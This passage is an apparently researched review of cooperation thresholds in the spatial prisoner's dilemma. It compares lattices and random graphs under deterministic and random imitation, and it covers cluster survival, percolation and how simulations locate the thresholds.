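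The scores around a long straight line of defectors, one player thick, show why. Each defector in the line has six cooperating neighbours and earns $6b$. The cooperators beside it earn 5, so the defectors don't switch. Those cooperators also have neighbours in the next row who earn the full 8, so they keep cooperating while $6b < 8$, or $b < 4/3$. Above $4/3$ they copy the defectors, and the line becomes three players thick. The outer defectors then earn only $3b$, less than the 5 across the border, and switch back. This is the pulsating network that Nowak saw at 1.35. A defector at the end of a line has seven cooperating neighbours, so the ends flicker once $7b > 8$, or $b > 8/7$.

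A group of defectors can also freeze on the random graph. A lone defector among cooperators earns $8b$, and its eight neighbours copy it. Each of them now has seven cooperating neighbours and earns $7b$, while the cooperators next to them earn 7, so none of the new defectors switches back. These cooperators also have cooperating neighbours who earn 8, so they keep cooperating while $7b < 8$. The group therefore stays frozen at nine defectors when $b < 8/7$.

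Durán and Mulet give a more general reason in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*. A defector whose neighbours all cooperate has the highest score possible in the game, so imitation cannot remove it. As on the lattice, the lower threshold $b_{c1}$ is at most $7/8$, which is outside the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why the random graph loses cooperation sooner

The frozen group of nine defectors also explains the first fall in cooperation on the random graph. Once $7b > 8$, the cooperators around the group copy its outer members. These new defectors also have seven cooperating neighbours each, so defection spreads from one ring of neighbours to the next. On the lattice, some of a lone defector's eight neighbours are also neighbours of one another, so they reduce each other's scores when they all defect. The highest-scoring of them earn $5b$ instead of $7b$, and the group starts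 to expand only when $b > 8/5$.

Durán and Mulet studied random regular graphs with various degrees under the same rule. They found that the share of cooperators jumps only at ratios of the two players' numbers of cooperating neighbours, and they divided the range of $b$ into three zones. For a degree $z$ above 4 they are:

- For $1 < b < z/(z-1)$, a cooperator outscores every defector that has fewer cooperating neighbours. Clusters of cooperators grow until isolated defectors stop them, and the share of cooperators settles at a high level.
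- For $z/(z-1) < b < 3/2$, the share of cooperators can keep fluctuating. Players on the borders switch back and forth, or lines of defectors travel through the clusters.
- For $3/2 < b < 2$, a cooperator with three or more cooperating neighbours loses to a defector with just one fewer. The share of cooperators settles at a low level.

For degree 8 the borders are $8/7$ and $3/2$, exactly where Segovia-Martin's curve has its first and last large drops. That study also found no stable clusters of cooperators at the temptations sampled between 1.15 and 1.45. At 1.45, about 180 clusters per run were still changing at the last step.

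Durán and Mulet's borders did not depend on the starting share of cooperators. The two studies agree, which suggests that the borders do not depend on the choice of graph either, so Segovia-Martin's use of a single graph is not a serious problem for locating the steps. Using a single graph matters more for the levels in the middle zone, because Durán and Mulet found that the particular graph and starting pattern affect whether the fluctuations appear.

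Degree 4 is an exception. Durán and Mulet found no fluctuating zone on random graphs of this degree, and the low level begins at $4/3$, whereas the four-neighbour lattice has a constantly changing pattern between $4/3$ and $3/2$. They could not derive this and conjecture that the changing pattern needs the spatial correlations of a lattice. Roca and colleagues compared lattices and random regular graphs with four, six and eight neighbours and found the borders in the same places on both networks.

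With six and eight neighbours, Roca and colleagues found much more cooperation on the lattice. They attribute this to triangles. Two randomly chosen neighbours of a player have a $3/7$ chance of being neighbours of each other on the eight-neighbour lattice, and zero chance on the four-neighbour lattice. On a lattice with triangles, a player who copies a cooperator is usually linked to some of that cooperator's cooperating neighbours, and so starts with a good score. To test whether the regular layout itself matters, they reshuffled links with a probability of 1 per cent, which creates shortcuts across the lattice but leaves most triangles intact. The outcome hardly changed.

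Durán and Mulet also let the degree vary between players, as in an Erdős-Rényi graph. Each degree contributes its own ratios, and larger graphs contain players with more neighbours, so the number of steps in the curve grows with the population. With an average degree of six, the curve had become much smoother by 10,000 players. Cooperation was higher than on a random regular graph of degree six, because well-connected cooperators can keep cooperating at high temptation and lead others to cooperate. Roca and colleagues' review, *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), also reports more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on Erdős-Rényi graphs than on random regular graphs when the average degree is eight.

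### The clusters that survive at high temptation

Above $b = 5/3$ on the lattice, the only cooperators left in Segovia-Martin's runs were in solid rectangles at least three players wide and long. Most of these rectangles were three-by-three blocks, which the central player protects up to $b = 8/3$.

A random regular graph has almost no such blocks, because it has hardly any short loops. The corresponding cluster is a star, made up of a cooperating hub and its eight cooperating neighbours, the leaves. The hub earns 8. Each leaf earns 1, because the hub is its only cooperating neighbour. A defector next to a leaf earns $b$, so when $b > 1$ it does not copy the leaf and the star cannot grow. The leaves copy the hub, which earns 8, and so keep cooperating until $b$ exceeds 8.

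| | Three-by-three block | Star of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Eight-neighbour lattice | Random regular graph of degree 8 |
| Central cooperator earns | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator on the rim earns | 3 or 5 | 1 |
| Best-placed defector outside earns | $3b$ | $b$ |
| Grows if | $b < 5/3$ | $b < 1$ |
| Stands still if | $5/3 < b < 8/3$ | $1 < b < 8$ |

Between $b = 1.80$ and 1.95, about three quarters of the surviving clusters on the random graph were stars of this kind. Another 14 per cent were double stars, in which two linked hubs share fourteen leaves.

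These scores apply only when no other cooperators are nearby. A random start contains many cooperators, which raise the scores of neighbouring defectors. A defector with five cooperating neighbours earns more than 8 when $b > 8/5$, and can then convert players on the rim of a block or star. When half the players cooperate at random, about 20 of the 10,000 are expected to start with a fully cooperating neighbourhood ($10{,}000/2^9$). Far fewer survive. At temptations just above $5/3$, Segovia-Martin counted 226 stable clusters in 1,000 runs on the lattice. There were 50 between 1.80 and 1.95, and eight at 2.00.

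On the random graph, an average of almost three stable clusters per run survived between 1.75 and 1.95. One likely reason is that stars repair themselves more easily. Suppose a hub has $m$ cooperating leaves, and one of its defecting neighbours has $q$ cooperating neighbours in total. In Segovia-Martin's analysis, that neighbour joins the star if

$$m > qb.$$

If a defecting leaf's only cooperating neighbour is the hub, $q = 1$, and two cooperating leaves are enough to bring back all the others at any $b$ below 2. In a three-by-three block, by contrast, a defector who replaces the middle player of one side has five cooperating neighbours and earns $5b$. The centre earns 7, so defection spreads when $b > 7/5$.

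Segovia-Martin uses the same inequality to explain why cooperation declines on the random graph between $b = 1.10$ and $b = 1.50$, and states that stars with up to five leaves stop growing when $q = 2$, which does not follow from the inequality. With $q = 2$ the condition is $m > 2b$, and $2b$ is at most 4 in the range studied, so a star with five leaves always meets it. A hub with three leaves fails the condition above $b = 3/2$, which matches where cooperation last falls.

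Most cooperation disappears at $b = 5/3$ on the lattice and at $b = 3/2$ on the random graph, but some cooperators survive, so neither value is $b_{c2}$ in the strict sense. A sufficiently large population with a random start will contain some blocks or stars that survive the early steps. The lattice's blocks fail only above $8/3$ and the random graph's stars only above 8, both beyond the usual range of $b$.

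Durán and Mulet similarly argue that a defector on a border earns at least $b$, because it has at least one cooperating neighbour, while no cooperator can earn more than $z$. Full defection is therefore certain only when $b > z$. They conclude that some cooperators always survive when $b < 2$, which is too strong for a finite population. The 1,000 lattice runs produced only 226 clusters, so most runs ended with no cooperators.

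### Is the drop kinetic?

Segovia-Martin argues that the collapse near $5/3$ is "kinetic rather than critical". On this view, as $b$ rises, the most resilient clusters remain viable but less resilient ones stop growing. Too few growing clusters are then left to fill the lattice in the time available, so cooperation drops without a phase transition.

Part of this argument treats $5 - 3b$ as the speed at which a block's border grows, so that growth slows towards zero as $b$ approaches $5/3$. But $5 - 3b$ is the difference between two scores, and its size does not matter under unconditional imitation. As Roca and colleagues point out, a flat border moves by one row per step or not at all. Segovia-Martin's own data confirm this, since the results at $b = 1.65$ and $b = 1.66$ are identical even though the supposed speed falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

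The published averages at 1.65 suggest that about 69 per cent of the populations reached the usual changing pattern and the other 31 per cent lost all their cooperators. Unfinished growth would instead leave the lattice partly filled in most runs. The mean share of cooperators is 0.209, with a standard deviation of 0.140. If a fraction $p$ of the runs ends at a common level $L$ and the rest in full defection, the mean is $pL$ and the standard deviation is $L\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives $p \approx 0.69$ and $L \approx 0.30$. This value of $L$ is the steady share that Nowak reported for this window. The number of clusters per run, 64.6 with a standard deviation of 43.3, also gives $p \approx 0.69$. The agreement is close, but the split is inferred from averages and not from a count of runs.

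The clusters that Segovia-Martin labels "unstable" at this temptation may also have finished developing. A cluster counts as stable only if it contains exactly the same players in two consecutive steps, so a single player joining or leaving makes a large cluster unstable. In a pattern that never stops changing, every cluster is labeled unstable. Waiting for all changes to stop does not always work. *On Arbitrarily Long Periodic Orbits of Evolutionary Games on Graphs* (2018) proves that under synchronous unconditional imitation, for any payoffs of a social dilemma, there is a graph with a repeating cycle of any chosen length.

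Longer runs support the view that the fall at $5/3$ is permanent. Roca and colleagues used the same rule and population size, but ran each simulation for 10,000 steps and drew a new random graph for every run. On the eight-neighbour lattice, they still found the main transition where a flat border stops moving, at $b = 5/3$ in the weak game. Their review describes the extinction transition under unconditional imitation as discontinuous. *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* also reports a jump in the shares of the two strategies and drastic changes in the average size of their clusters.

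Segovia-Martin is right that rare surviving clusters matter, but population size limits them more than run length does. If clusters that can grow arise independently in different parts of the lattice, a lattice with four times as many players would lose all its cooperators in about 1 per cent of runs ($0.31^4$) instead of 31 per cent. The mean share of cooperators between $8/5$ and $5/3$ would rise from 0.21 to about 0.30. The trace of cooperation above $5/3$ would remain near 0.0002, because the number of surviving blocks grows in proportion to the lattice. A very large lattice would therefore still show two abrupt falls. The second, from 0.30 to nearly zero, is a discontinuous transition in the level of cooperation but not strictly an extinction.

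The results on the random graph are similar. At $b = 3/2$, the mean and standard deviation fit a mixture in which two thirds of the runs have a cooperator share of about 0.10 and the rest have almost none. At $b = 1.55$, a few runs still contained many changing clusters after 100 steps, so longer runs could change the average. The number of stable clusters per run rises from 0.3 at $b = 1.55$ to 2.9 at $b = 1.75$ before it falls again. Segovia-Martin's explanation for higher temptations, that interference from stray cooperators increasingly prevents stars from forming, is therefore incomplete.

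### When the starting share matters

Segovia-Martin always started with about half the players cooperating. On the eight-neighbour lattice, Roca and colleagues found the main transition in the same place whether one third, one half or two thirds of the players cooperated at the start. A large random population nearly always contains a small cluster of cooperators that can grow. When $b$ is below $5/3$, two adjacent rows of three cooperators can do so, because the middle player of each row earns 5 and the defector facing it earns $3b$.

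Durán and Mulet varied the starting share of cooperators from 0.2 to 0.9 on random regular graphs. With five or more neighbours per player, the final share was almost the same for nearly all starting values. With fewer neighbours, it clearly depended on the starting share, but still jumped at the same temptation values.

The dependence is easiest to see with two neighbours, when the players form rings. A stretch of one or two cooperators disappears, because each of them has a defecting neighbour who earns more than anyone in the stretch. In a stretch of three, the middle player earns 2 and the other two copy it, unless a nearby defector has cooperators on both sides and earns $2b$. Durán and Mulet worked through all the cases and obtained the final share of cooperators for a starting share $p$:

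$$\rho = p^3(3 - 8p + 13p^2 - 12p^3 + 7p^4 - 2p^5).$$

A population that starts with 50 per cent cooperators ends with about 14 per cent, and one that starts with 90 per cent ends with about 72 per cent. The temptation does not appear in the formula, because no ratio of scores on a ring lies between 1 and 2.

The four-neighbour lattice also depends on its starting share. Yang, Rong and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, asked how many players must cooperate at the start for the final pattern to contain a giant connected cluster of cooperators. This is a question of percolation, the study of when randomly placed sites join into a cluster that spans the whole system. They used unconditional imitation with one-at-a-time updating, on lattices of up to 1600 by 1600 players. The critical starting share depended only on which of four ranges contained $b$:

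| $b$ | Critical starting share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| $1 < b < 4/3$ | 0.7551 |
| $4/3 < b < 3/2$ | 1 |
| $3/2 < b < 2$ | 0.9553 |
| $b > 2$ | 1 |

If players never changed strategy, a starting share of cooperators of about 0.593 would be enough for a giant cluster, so the game makes one harder to obtain even at low temptation. A critical share of 1 means a single defector can prevent a giant cluster. At temptations between $4/3$ and $3/2$, the defector's descendants form a net across the lattice that separates many small groups of cooperators. At temptations above 2, no cooperators survive.

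The borders between these ranges are the same ones that Schweitzer and colleagues derived for synchronous updating. They come from the ranking of scores, so the order of updates does not affect where behaviour changes on this lattice. The critical shares differ from the thresholds $b_{c1}$ and $b_{c2}$. They describe how cooperators are connected at a given temptation, and a lattice with a giant cluster of cooperators can still contain many defectors.

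Researchers disagree about what kind of percolation this is. Physicists classify such transitions by exponents that describe how the largest cluster and its fluctuations between runs change with system size. Below $4/3$, Yang and colleagues measured exponents of 0.051 and 0.908, close to the 0.052 and 0.896 of ordinary site percolation. Between $3/2$ and 2, they found 0.082 and 0.856 and assigned the transition to invasion percolation with trapping, for which they give 0.084 and 0.832. Invasion percolation with trapping models one fluid displacing another that can become enclosed. *Percolation in spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2015) places all the transitions on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices in the ordinary random class. The review *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) reports both conclusions without choosing between them.

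The number of neighbours matters here as well. On the triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours, the 2015 study of the three lattices found that cooperators form a spanning cluster at low temptation whatever the starting shares. On random graphs, *Cooperation percolation in spatial evolutionary games* (2019) found two transitions as the starting share of cooperators rises. The largest cooperator cluster first grows continuously from zero, then jumps from a small part of the population to a very large one.

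## The square lattice with random imitation: both thresholds measured

Under best-neighbour imitation on the eight-neighbour lattice, defectors can survive at any temptation above 1, and blocks of nine cooperators can survive far beyond the usual range of $b$. Both can survive because certain players never switch under this deterministic rule. Under the Fermi rule, any player with a neighbour of the other kind may switch. Szabó and Tőke simulated the Fermi rule on the square lattice in 1998 and found two clear thresholds.

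### Results for four neighbours

In Szabó and Tőke's model, players update one at a time and also play against themselves, so a cooperator surrounded by four cooperators earns 5 and a defector in the same place earns $4b$. The runs started from random mixtures of cooperators and defectors on lattices with 200 to 1000 players on a side and opposite edges joined. Szabó and Tőke used the largest lattices near the thresholds, where random fluctuations matter most. They considered only noise levels $K$ below 1.

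With noise $K = 0.1$, the share of cooperators falls steadily as the temptation $b$ rises. It is 51.5 per cent at $b = 1.4$ and reaches zero at $b_{c2} = 1.8472$. With $K = 0.5$, everyone ends up cooperating below $b_{c1} = 1.2687$ and defecting above $b_{c2} = 1.6644$. Szabó and Tőke give no lower threshold for $K = 0.1$, but it must be below 1.222, because their picture of the lattice at $b = 1.222$ still contains scattered defectors.

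The deterministic staircase remains visible at low noise. With $K = 0.1$, cooperation drops most steeply near $b = 4/3$, where a defector with three cooperating neighbours overtakes a cooperator who earns 4, and near $b = 3/2$, where a defector with two overtakes a cooperator who earns 3. These drops sharpen as $K$ falls and blur at higher noise.

Both transitions are continuous, so the losing strategy's share falls to zero without a jump. Close to a threshold, this share is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to a power $\beta$. Szabó and Tőke fitted $\beta = 0.56$ at the upper threshold for $K = 0.1$, and 0.62 and 0.59 at the lower and upper thresholds for $K = 0.5$. All three agree, within their errors, with the value of about 0.58 for two-dimensional directed percolation, a class of continuous transitions into an absorbing state that includes the dying out of an epidemic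 in simple models when infection becomes too slow. With this exponent, halving the distance to the threshold reduces the losing strategy's share by only a third, so the curve gets steeper as it approaches the threshold.

Janssen and Grassberger had conjectured that transitions into a single absorbing state generally belong to this class unless the system has a special symmetry. Szabó and Tőke's model is unusual in having two absorbing states, one on either side of the coexistence region, and it appears to follow the conjecture at both transitions. In *Phase diagram and criticality of the two-dimensional prisoner's dilemma model* (2017), Santos, Ferreira and Figueiredo later measured both transitions at $K = 1$, with and without self-interaction, and found four exponents between 0.557 and 0.587.

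Szabó and Tőke also tried to calculate the share of cooperators from the frequencies of small patterns of players. The pair approximation, which tracks only neighbouring pairs, differs markedly from the simulations. Patterns of four, five or six players give good results inside the coexistence region but fail at its borders, where the four- and six-player versions predict that cooperation falls linearly to zero and the five-player version predicts a sudden jump. Such small patterns cannot capture the encounters between groups, which may start far apart, that determine the outcome near a threshold.

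### Wandering defectors near the lower threshold

Just above the lower threshold, the few remaining defectors live in small groups, which Szabó and Tőke call gangs. A lone defector among cooperators earns $4b$. Each of its neighbours earns 4, from three cooperating neighbours and the game against itself. At any $b$ above 1, the defector has the higher score, and before long one of its neighbours copies it. The scores around the resulting pair, in bold, are

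$$
\begin{array}{cccc}
5 & 4 & 4 & 5\\
4 & \mathbf{3b} & \mathbf{3b} & 4\\
5 & 4 & 4 & 5
\end{array}
$$

Each defector now has the other as a neighbour in place of a cooperator, so it earns $3b$, while each of the six cooperators next to the pair earns 4. Below $b = 4/3$ the defectors earn less than these cooperators, and one of them soon switches to cooperation. If the original defector switches, the newcomer remains, and the lone defector's position has moved by one site. Repeated many times, this produces a random walk.

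The Fermi rule also gives the odds. A cooperator and a defector who face each other are equally likely to consider copying one another, so the pair shrinks more often than it grows by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{4-3b}{K}\right).$$

This factor is about 28 with $K = 0.1$ and $b = 1.222$, but only about 1.5 with $K = 0.5$ at the measured threshold of 1.2687. The pair therefore still tends to shrink at temptations where defectors can persist. Defectors persist because a pair sometimes gains a third member instead, and a larger gang can split into two that wander separately.

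Gangs disappear in two ways. When two gangs collide they can merge, and the merged gang then tends to shrink back to the size of one. A lone defector can also copy a cooperator, even though the defector's score is higher. With $K = 0.5$ at the threshold, about one lone defector in ten does this before a neighbour copies it. With $K = 0.1$ and $b = 1.222$, only about one in 7,000 does, so collisions cause most of the losses. Below the lower threshold, splitting cannot make up for these losses, and the gangs die out.

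These odds change quickly with the temptation when noise is low. Between $b = 1.20$ and $b = 1.25$, the factor for the pair falls from 55 to 12 with $K = 0.1$, but only from 2.2 to 1.6 with $K = 0.5$. Szabó and Tőke attribute the lack of a clear power law near the lower threshold at $K = 0.1$ to this sensitivity. They therefore repeated the simulations with $K = 0.5$, and the power law appeared near both thresholds.

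### The lower threshold without self-interaction

If players don't play against themselves, each cooperator facing the pair earns 3 instead of 4, while the defectors still earn $3b$. The payoffs are then equal at $b = 1$ instead of $b = 4/3$. Every prisoner's dilemma has $b > 1$, so the pair tends to grow from the start. Defectors wander without multiplying only when $b$ is below 1, where a pair shrinks but a lone defector can still earn more than its neighbours.

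Santos and colleagues simulated both versions on lattices of up to 200 by 200 players. Ferreira, Lipowski and colleagues (2016), in *Prisoner's dilemma on directed networks*, compared the upper thresholds that earlier papers had found with and without self-interaction. Together with the values from Szabó and Tőke and from Szabó and Fáth, the results for four neighbours are:

| Self-interaction | $K$ | $b_{c1}$ | $b_{c2}$ | Source |
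|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.1 | not given | 1.8472 | Szabó and Tőke |
| Yes | 0.5 | 1.2687 | 1.6644 | Szabó and Tőke |
| Yes | 1.0 | 1.3110 | 1.6305 | Santos and colleagues |
| No | 0.1 | not given | about 1.035 | Ferreira and colleagues |
| No | 0.4 | 0.9520 | 1.0728 | Szabó and Fáth |
| No | 1.0 | 0.9765 | 1.0354 | Santos and colleagues |

With $K = 1$, the lower threshold is about 0.02 below the point at which a pair of defectors breaks even, which is $4/3$ with self-interaction and 1 without it. The break-even calculation therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in the lower threshold between the two versions. Self-interaction also widens the coexistence region from 0.06 to 0.32. Santos and colleagues describe Szabó and Tőke's model as one without self-interaction, but its payoffs include it, and the two sets of thresholds should not be mixed.

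The range of full cooperation above $b = 1$ is less surprising than it looks. With self-interaction, a player with $n$ cooperating neighbours earns $n + 1$ by cooperating and $bn$ by defecting, so defection pays only if

$$b > 1 + \frac{1}{n}.$$

A player with four cooperating neighbours earns more by defecting only if $b > 5/4$. Below $5/4$, cooperating earns a player more whatever its neighbours do, so the game as a whole is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Defectors can still spread there, because imitating players compare their payoffs with their neighbours' payoffs, not with what they would earn by switching. With $K = 0.5$, everyone cooperates up to $b = 1.2687$, so a player surrounded by cooperators would gain by defecting in only a narrow part of the full-cooperation range, from 1.25 to 1.2687. With $K = 1$, this part extends to 1.3110.

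Santos and colleagues also report lower thresholds for zero noise, where a player copies only a neighbour with a higher score: $3/4$ without self-interaction and 1 with it. A lone defector earns $4b$, while each of its neighbours earns 3 without self-interaction and 4 with it, so the defector can switch only if $b$ is below $3/4$ or 1, respectively. Above these values, gangs can still merge, but the last one on a finite lattice can never vanish. It makes up a negligible share of a large population, and the plot of the transition at $3/4$ has to magnify the range between 99.9 and 100 per cent cooperators. Defectors may therefore need a temptation above these thresholds to keep a lasting share of a very large population.

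With more neighbours, one extra game against oneself counts for less. If a player has $z$ neighbours and the network contains no triangles, each defector in a pair earns $(z-1)b$ and the cooperators facing it earn $z$. These payoffs are equal at $b = z/(z-1)$, which approaches 1 as $z$ grows. Ferreira and colleagues derive the same expression for directed networks, in which neighbour relations need not be mutual. With four neighbours each and $K = 1$, their simulations gave thresholds of 1.274 and 3.14 with self-interaction. Without it, the lower threshold was slightly below 1 and the upper one slightly above 1.

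### Colonies of cooperators near the upper threshold

Just below the upper threshold, a few colonies of cooperators remain in a lattice of defectors. Szabó and Tőke observed these colonies continually moving and changing size and shape. A colony can split or disappear, and two colonies that meet can unite, which improves their chances of survival.

A lone cooperator is unlikely to survive, because it earns 1 from the game against itself while each defector next to it earns $b$. Two adjacent cooperators each earn 2, while the defectors next to them still earn $b$, so the pair tends to grow at any temptation below 2. At the measured threshold for $K = 0.1$, the pair gains a member almost five times as often as it loses one.

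But the colony's shape soon becomes a problem. If the new member joins at the side of the pair, the three cooperators form an L. The defector in the angle of the L now has two cooperating neighbours and earns $2b$, or about 3.7 at this threshold. The cooperators at the two ends earn 2 each, so either may copy that defector. If the one from the original pair does, the two remaining cooperators form a pair in a different position, so the colony has moved. In larger colonies, a defector with two cooperating neighbours can also convert cooperators who earn 3. Szabó and Tőke note that compact colonies would suit cooperators best but that defectors make such colonies rare.

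Self-interaction matters even more at the upper threshold than at the lower one. Without it, each cooperator in a pair earns 1, which is less than the defectors earn as soon as $b$ exceeds 1.

| | With self-interaction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Each defector in a pair among cooperators earns | $3b$ | $3b$ |
| Each cooperator facing the pair earns | 4 | 3 |
| The pair of defectors tends to shrink if | $b < 4/3$ | $b < 1$ |
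| Each cooperator in a pair among defectors earns | 2 | 1 |
| Each defector facing the pair earns | $b$ | $b$ |
| The pair of cooperators tends to grow if | $b < 2$ | $b < 1$ |

As the noise $K$ goes to zero, the measured upper threshold $b_{c2}$ approaches the values in the last row, which are 2 with self-interaction (Santos and colleagues) and 1 without it (Szabó and colleagues). At moderate noise, the threshold without self-interaction is slightly above 1, so larger clusters must compensate for the weakness of pairs.

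Hauert and Szabó saw clusters drift, split and merge in the same way without self-interaction. In their game, the temptation is $1 + r$ and the sucker's payoff is $-r$, so a cooperator loses $r$ to each defecting neighbour. With $K = 0.1$, cooperators died out at $r = 0.0211$, a temptation of 1.0211. In the weak game, where the sucker's payoff is zero, they last until about 1.035. Hauert and Szabó add that clusters take over defectors' territory only slowly because the clusters move at random.

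### Eight neighbours

Szabó and Tőke repeated the simulations with eight neighbours, again with self-interaction. Both thresholds were lower than with four neighbours, and the upper one was below 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5). At low noise, the share of cooperators fell in steps near $8/7$, $7/6$, $6/5$ and $5/4$. As noise increased, the steps disappeared and the exponents at both thresholds came close to the directed-percolation value.

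The triangles of the eight-neighbour lattice help explain why defectors spread at a lower $b$ there. Two defectors side by side earn $7b$ each. Six neighbouring cooperators face only one of them and earn 8, while four face both and earn 7. Those four earn less than the defectors as soon as $b$ exceeds 1, and the other six do once $b$ exceeds $8/7$. On the four-neighbour lattice, no cooperator facing a pair earns less than the defectors until $b$ exceeds $4/3$. Szabó and Tőke expected the lower threshold to approach 1 as the number of neighbours increases.

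### What randomness changes at the two ends

Random imitation helps cooperators at low temptation. On the deterministic four-neighbour lattice with self-interaction, by contrast, a lone defector survives at any temptation between 1 and $4/3$. Below $5/4$ it does not spread, because its neighbours see cooperators who earn 5, more than the defector's $4b$. Between $5/4$ and $4/3$ the four neighbours copy it, but each then sees a cooperator who earns 4, more than its own $3b$, and switches back one step later. The pattern therefore alternates between a single defector and a cross of five. How many such defectors remain depends on the starting pattern.

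Under random imitation, these isolated defectors move around, so they can meet, merge and disappear. Below $b_{c1}$ none remain, and the population can reach full cooperation even with a temptation above 1, which the deterministic rule cannot guarantee. In the coexistence region, the final share of defectors no longer depends on the initial state. Without self-interaction, random imitation still removes isolated defectors, but only at temptations below 1, which are outside the prisoner's dilemma.

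Random imitation hurts cooperators at high temptation. On the eight-neighbour lattice, it gradually breaks up the blocks of nine cooperators that best-neighbour imitation preserves, and the upper threshold falls below 1.4. Cooperators therefore die out throughout the window between $9/5$ and 2, where Nowak and May found patterns that never stopped changing and a steady share of cooperators.

In that window, cooperators can advance along straight borders only if a whole stretch of the border switches at the same time, as the dispute over synchronous updating showed. Under the Fermi rule, a defector that switches to cooperation alone earns only 4, while the defectors beside it now earn at least 7.2, so it is likely to copy one of them.

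### Earlier evidence from the window

Two years before Szabó and Tőke's paper, Mukherji and colleagues found that random disturbances eliminate cooperation in this window. *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications* (Saif and Gade, 2009) describes how they kept best-neighbour imitation but tried several kinds of disturbance. In some runs, players did not all update together. In others, cooperators and defectors appeared at random sites, or cooperators spontaneously became defectors with some probability at each step. The runs with spontaneous defection used a 100 by 100 lattice, started with 90 per cent cooperators and lasted 500 generations. Cooperation fell quickly as the probability of spontaneous defection rose, and above a certain value everyone defected.

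Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied, much as they had to Huberman and Glance, that cooperation survives at other temptations. They also objected that spontaneous defection was "well chosen for attempting to eliminate cooperators", since it pushes players only towards defection. Saif and Gade's own simulations support the reply at low temptation. With $b = 1.05$, cooperators persisted until the probability of spontaneous defection reached 0.27 per step. Spontaneous defection also makes full cooperation impossible, so all-defect is the only absorbing state in this variant.

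Cooperation in the window is far more fragile. Mukherji and colleagues found that it disappears if only about 15 per cent of the players update out of step with the others, according to *Robustness and fragility* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024). Saif and Gade obtained a similar figure for partly synchronous updating, in which each player updates with a fixed probability at every step. With the temptation set to 1.83, cooperators survived only if this probability was at least about 0.9, so they died out if more than roughly one player in ten skipped its turn.

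Random choices of strategy have a similar effect. Izquierdo and colleagues ran the game with $b = 1.85$ on an 81 by 81 lattice and let players occasionally pick a strategy at random instead of copying the best scorer. When players chose at random 4 per cent of the time, the share of cooperators fell from about 32 to 15 per cent. When they chose at random 5 per cent of the time, the share was about 3 per cent, and random choices alone accounted for 2.5 percentage points of that.

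At $b = 1.3$, by contrast, cooperation rose from a quarter of the players at the start to more than half in the long run, even though Izquierdo and colleagues kept the 5 per cent of random choices, let players update one at a time, removed self-interaction and raised the payoff for mutual defection to 0.1. However, players still copied the best scorer most of the time, which favours cooperators more than random imitation does.

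## How the thresholds are located in simulations

Under random imitation, the losing strategy's share of the population falls gradually to zero as the temptation approaches the threshold, so a single run can't show where the threshold lies. Near the threshold, the population takes very long to settle, and the share is so small that chance can wipe out the strategy too early. Researchers therefore measure the share at some distance from the threshold and extrapolate, or they examine how the share falls over time. Santos, Ferreira and Figueiredo used both methods in their 2017 study of the square lattice.

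### Three phases on the square lattice

Santos and colleagues simulated the four-neighbour game with and without self-interaction, using the Fermi rule and updating one player at a time. They mapped the outcome for each combination of temptation $b$ and noise $K$. The thresholds $b_{c1}$ and $b_{c2}$ form two lines on this map that separate full cooperation, coexistence and full defection. With self-interaction, the upper line falls from 2 towards $3/2$ as noise increases. Without it, the upper line starts at 1, rises slightly and returns to 1.

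| Self-interaction | $K$ | $b_{c1}$ | $b_{c2}$ | $\beta$ at $b_{c1}$ and $b_{c2}$ | $\alpha$ at $b_{c1}$ and $b_{c2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0.9765 | 1.0354 | 0.568, 0.587 | 0.443, 0.455 |
| No | 10 | 0.9977 | 1.0015 | 0.587, 0.568 | 0.435, 0.441 |
| Yes | 1 | 1.3110 | 1.6305 | 0.568, 0.557 | 0.430, 0.435 |
| Yes | 100 | 1.462 | 1.540 | 0.56, 0.58 | 0.435, 0.467 |
| Directed percolation | | | | 0.584 | 0.451 |

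The exponent $\beta$ relates the losing strategy's long-run share to the distance from the threshold, and $\alpha$ describes how that share falls over time at the threshold.

With self-interaction, the coexistence region narrows from 0.32 at $K = 1$ to 0.08 at $K = 100$. Santos and colleagues conclude that the region persists at high noise, whereas a schematic diagram by Szabó and Fáth shows it disappearing. The simulations by Santos and colleagues establish coexistence at $K = 100$, but the region might still vanish in the limit of infinite noise.

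### From single runs to a curve

To find the thresholds at a given noise level, Santos and colleagues first measured the share of cooperators at many temptations:

1. Fill the lattice at random with equal shares of cooperators and defectors.
2. Run the game for 100,000 Monte Carlo steps and discard the results.
3. Average the share of cooperators over up to 100,000 further steps.
4. Repeat with new random starts, usually 200 in all, and average the results.
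5. Change $b$ and start again.

The discarded steps are called the transient. Just above the upper threshold, $b_{c2}$, cooperators start as half the population and die out slowly. If the run stops too soon, some remain, and $b_{c2}$ seems higher than it is. Just below the lower threshold, $b_{c1}$, defectors also die out slowly, so stopping too soon makes $b_{c1}$ seem lower than it is. Short runs therefore make the coexistence region look too wide.

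The time a population needs to settle grows without limit as the temptation approaches a threshold. Hinrichsen (2000), in the review *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, calls this critical slowing down. In two-dimensional directed percolation, the settling time is proportional to $\Delta^{-1.295}$, where $\Delta$ is the distance from the threshold. Simulations ten times closer to the threshold therefore need to run about 20 times as long.

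### Chance extinction in finite populations

Cooperators can die out by chance on a small lattice, which makes the coexistence region look too narrow. Short runs cause the opposite error. If cooperators make up 1 per cent of the population in the long run, a lattice of 200 by 200 players has only 400 of them, gathered in colonies that may all happen to vanish. A lattice of 1000 by 1000 players has 25 times as many colonies, so it is less likely that all of them will vanish.

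In the coexistence region, the time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of players, as *Quasi-stationary analysis of the contact process on annealed scale-free networks* (2011) notes for the contact process, a simple model of an epidemic. At the threshold, the time grows only as a power of the lattice's side $L$, roughly as $L^{1.76}$ in two dimensions, so doubling the side multiplies it by about 3.4.

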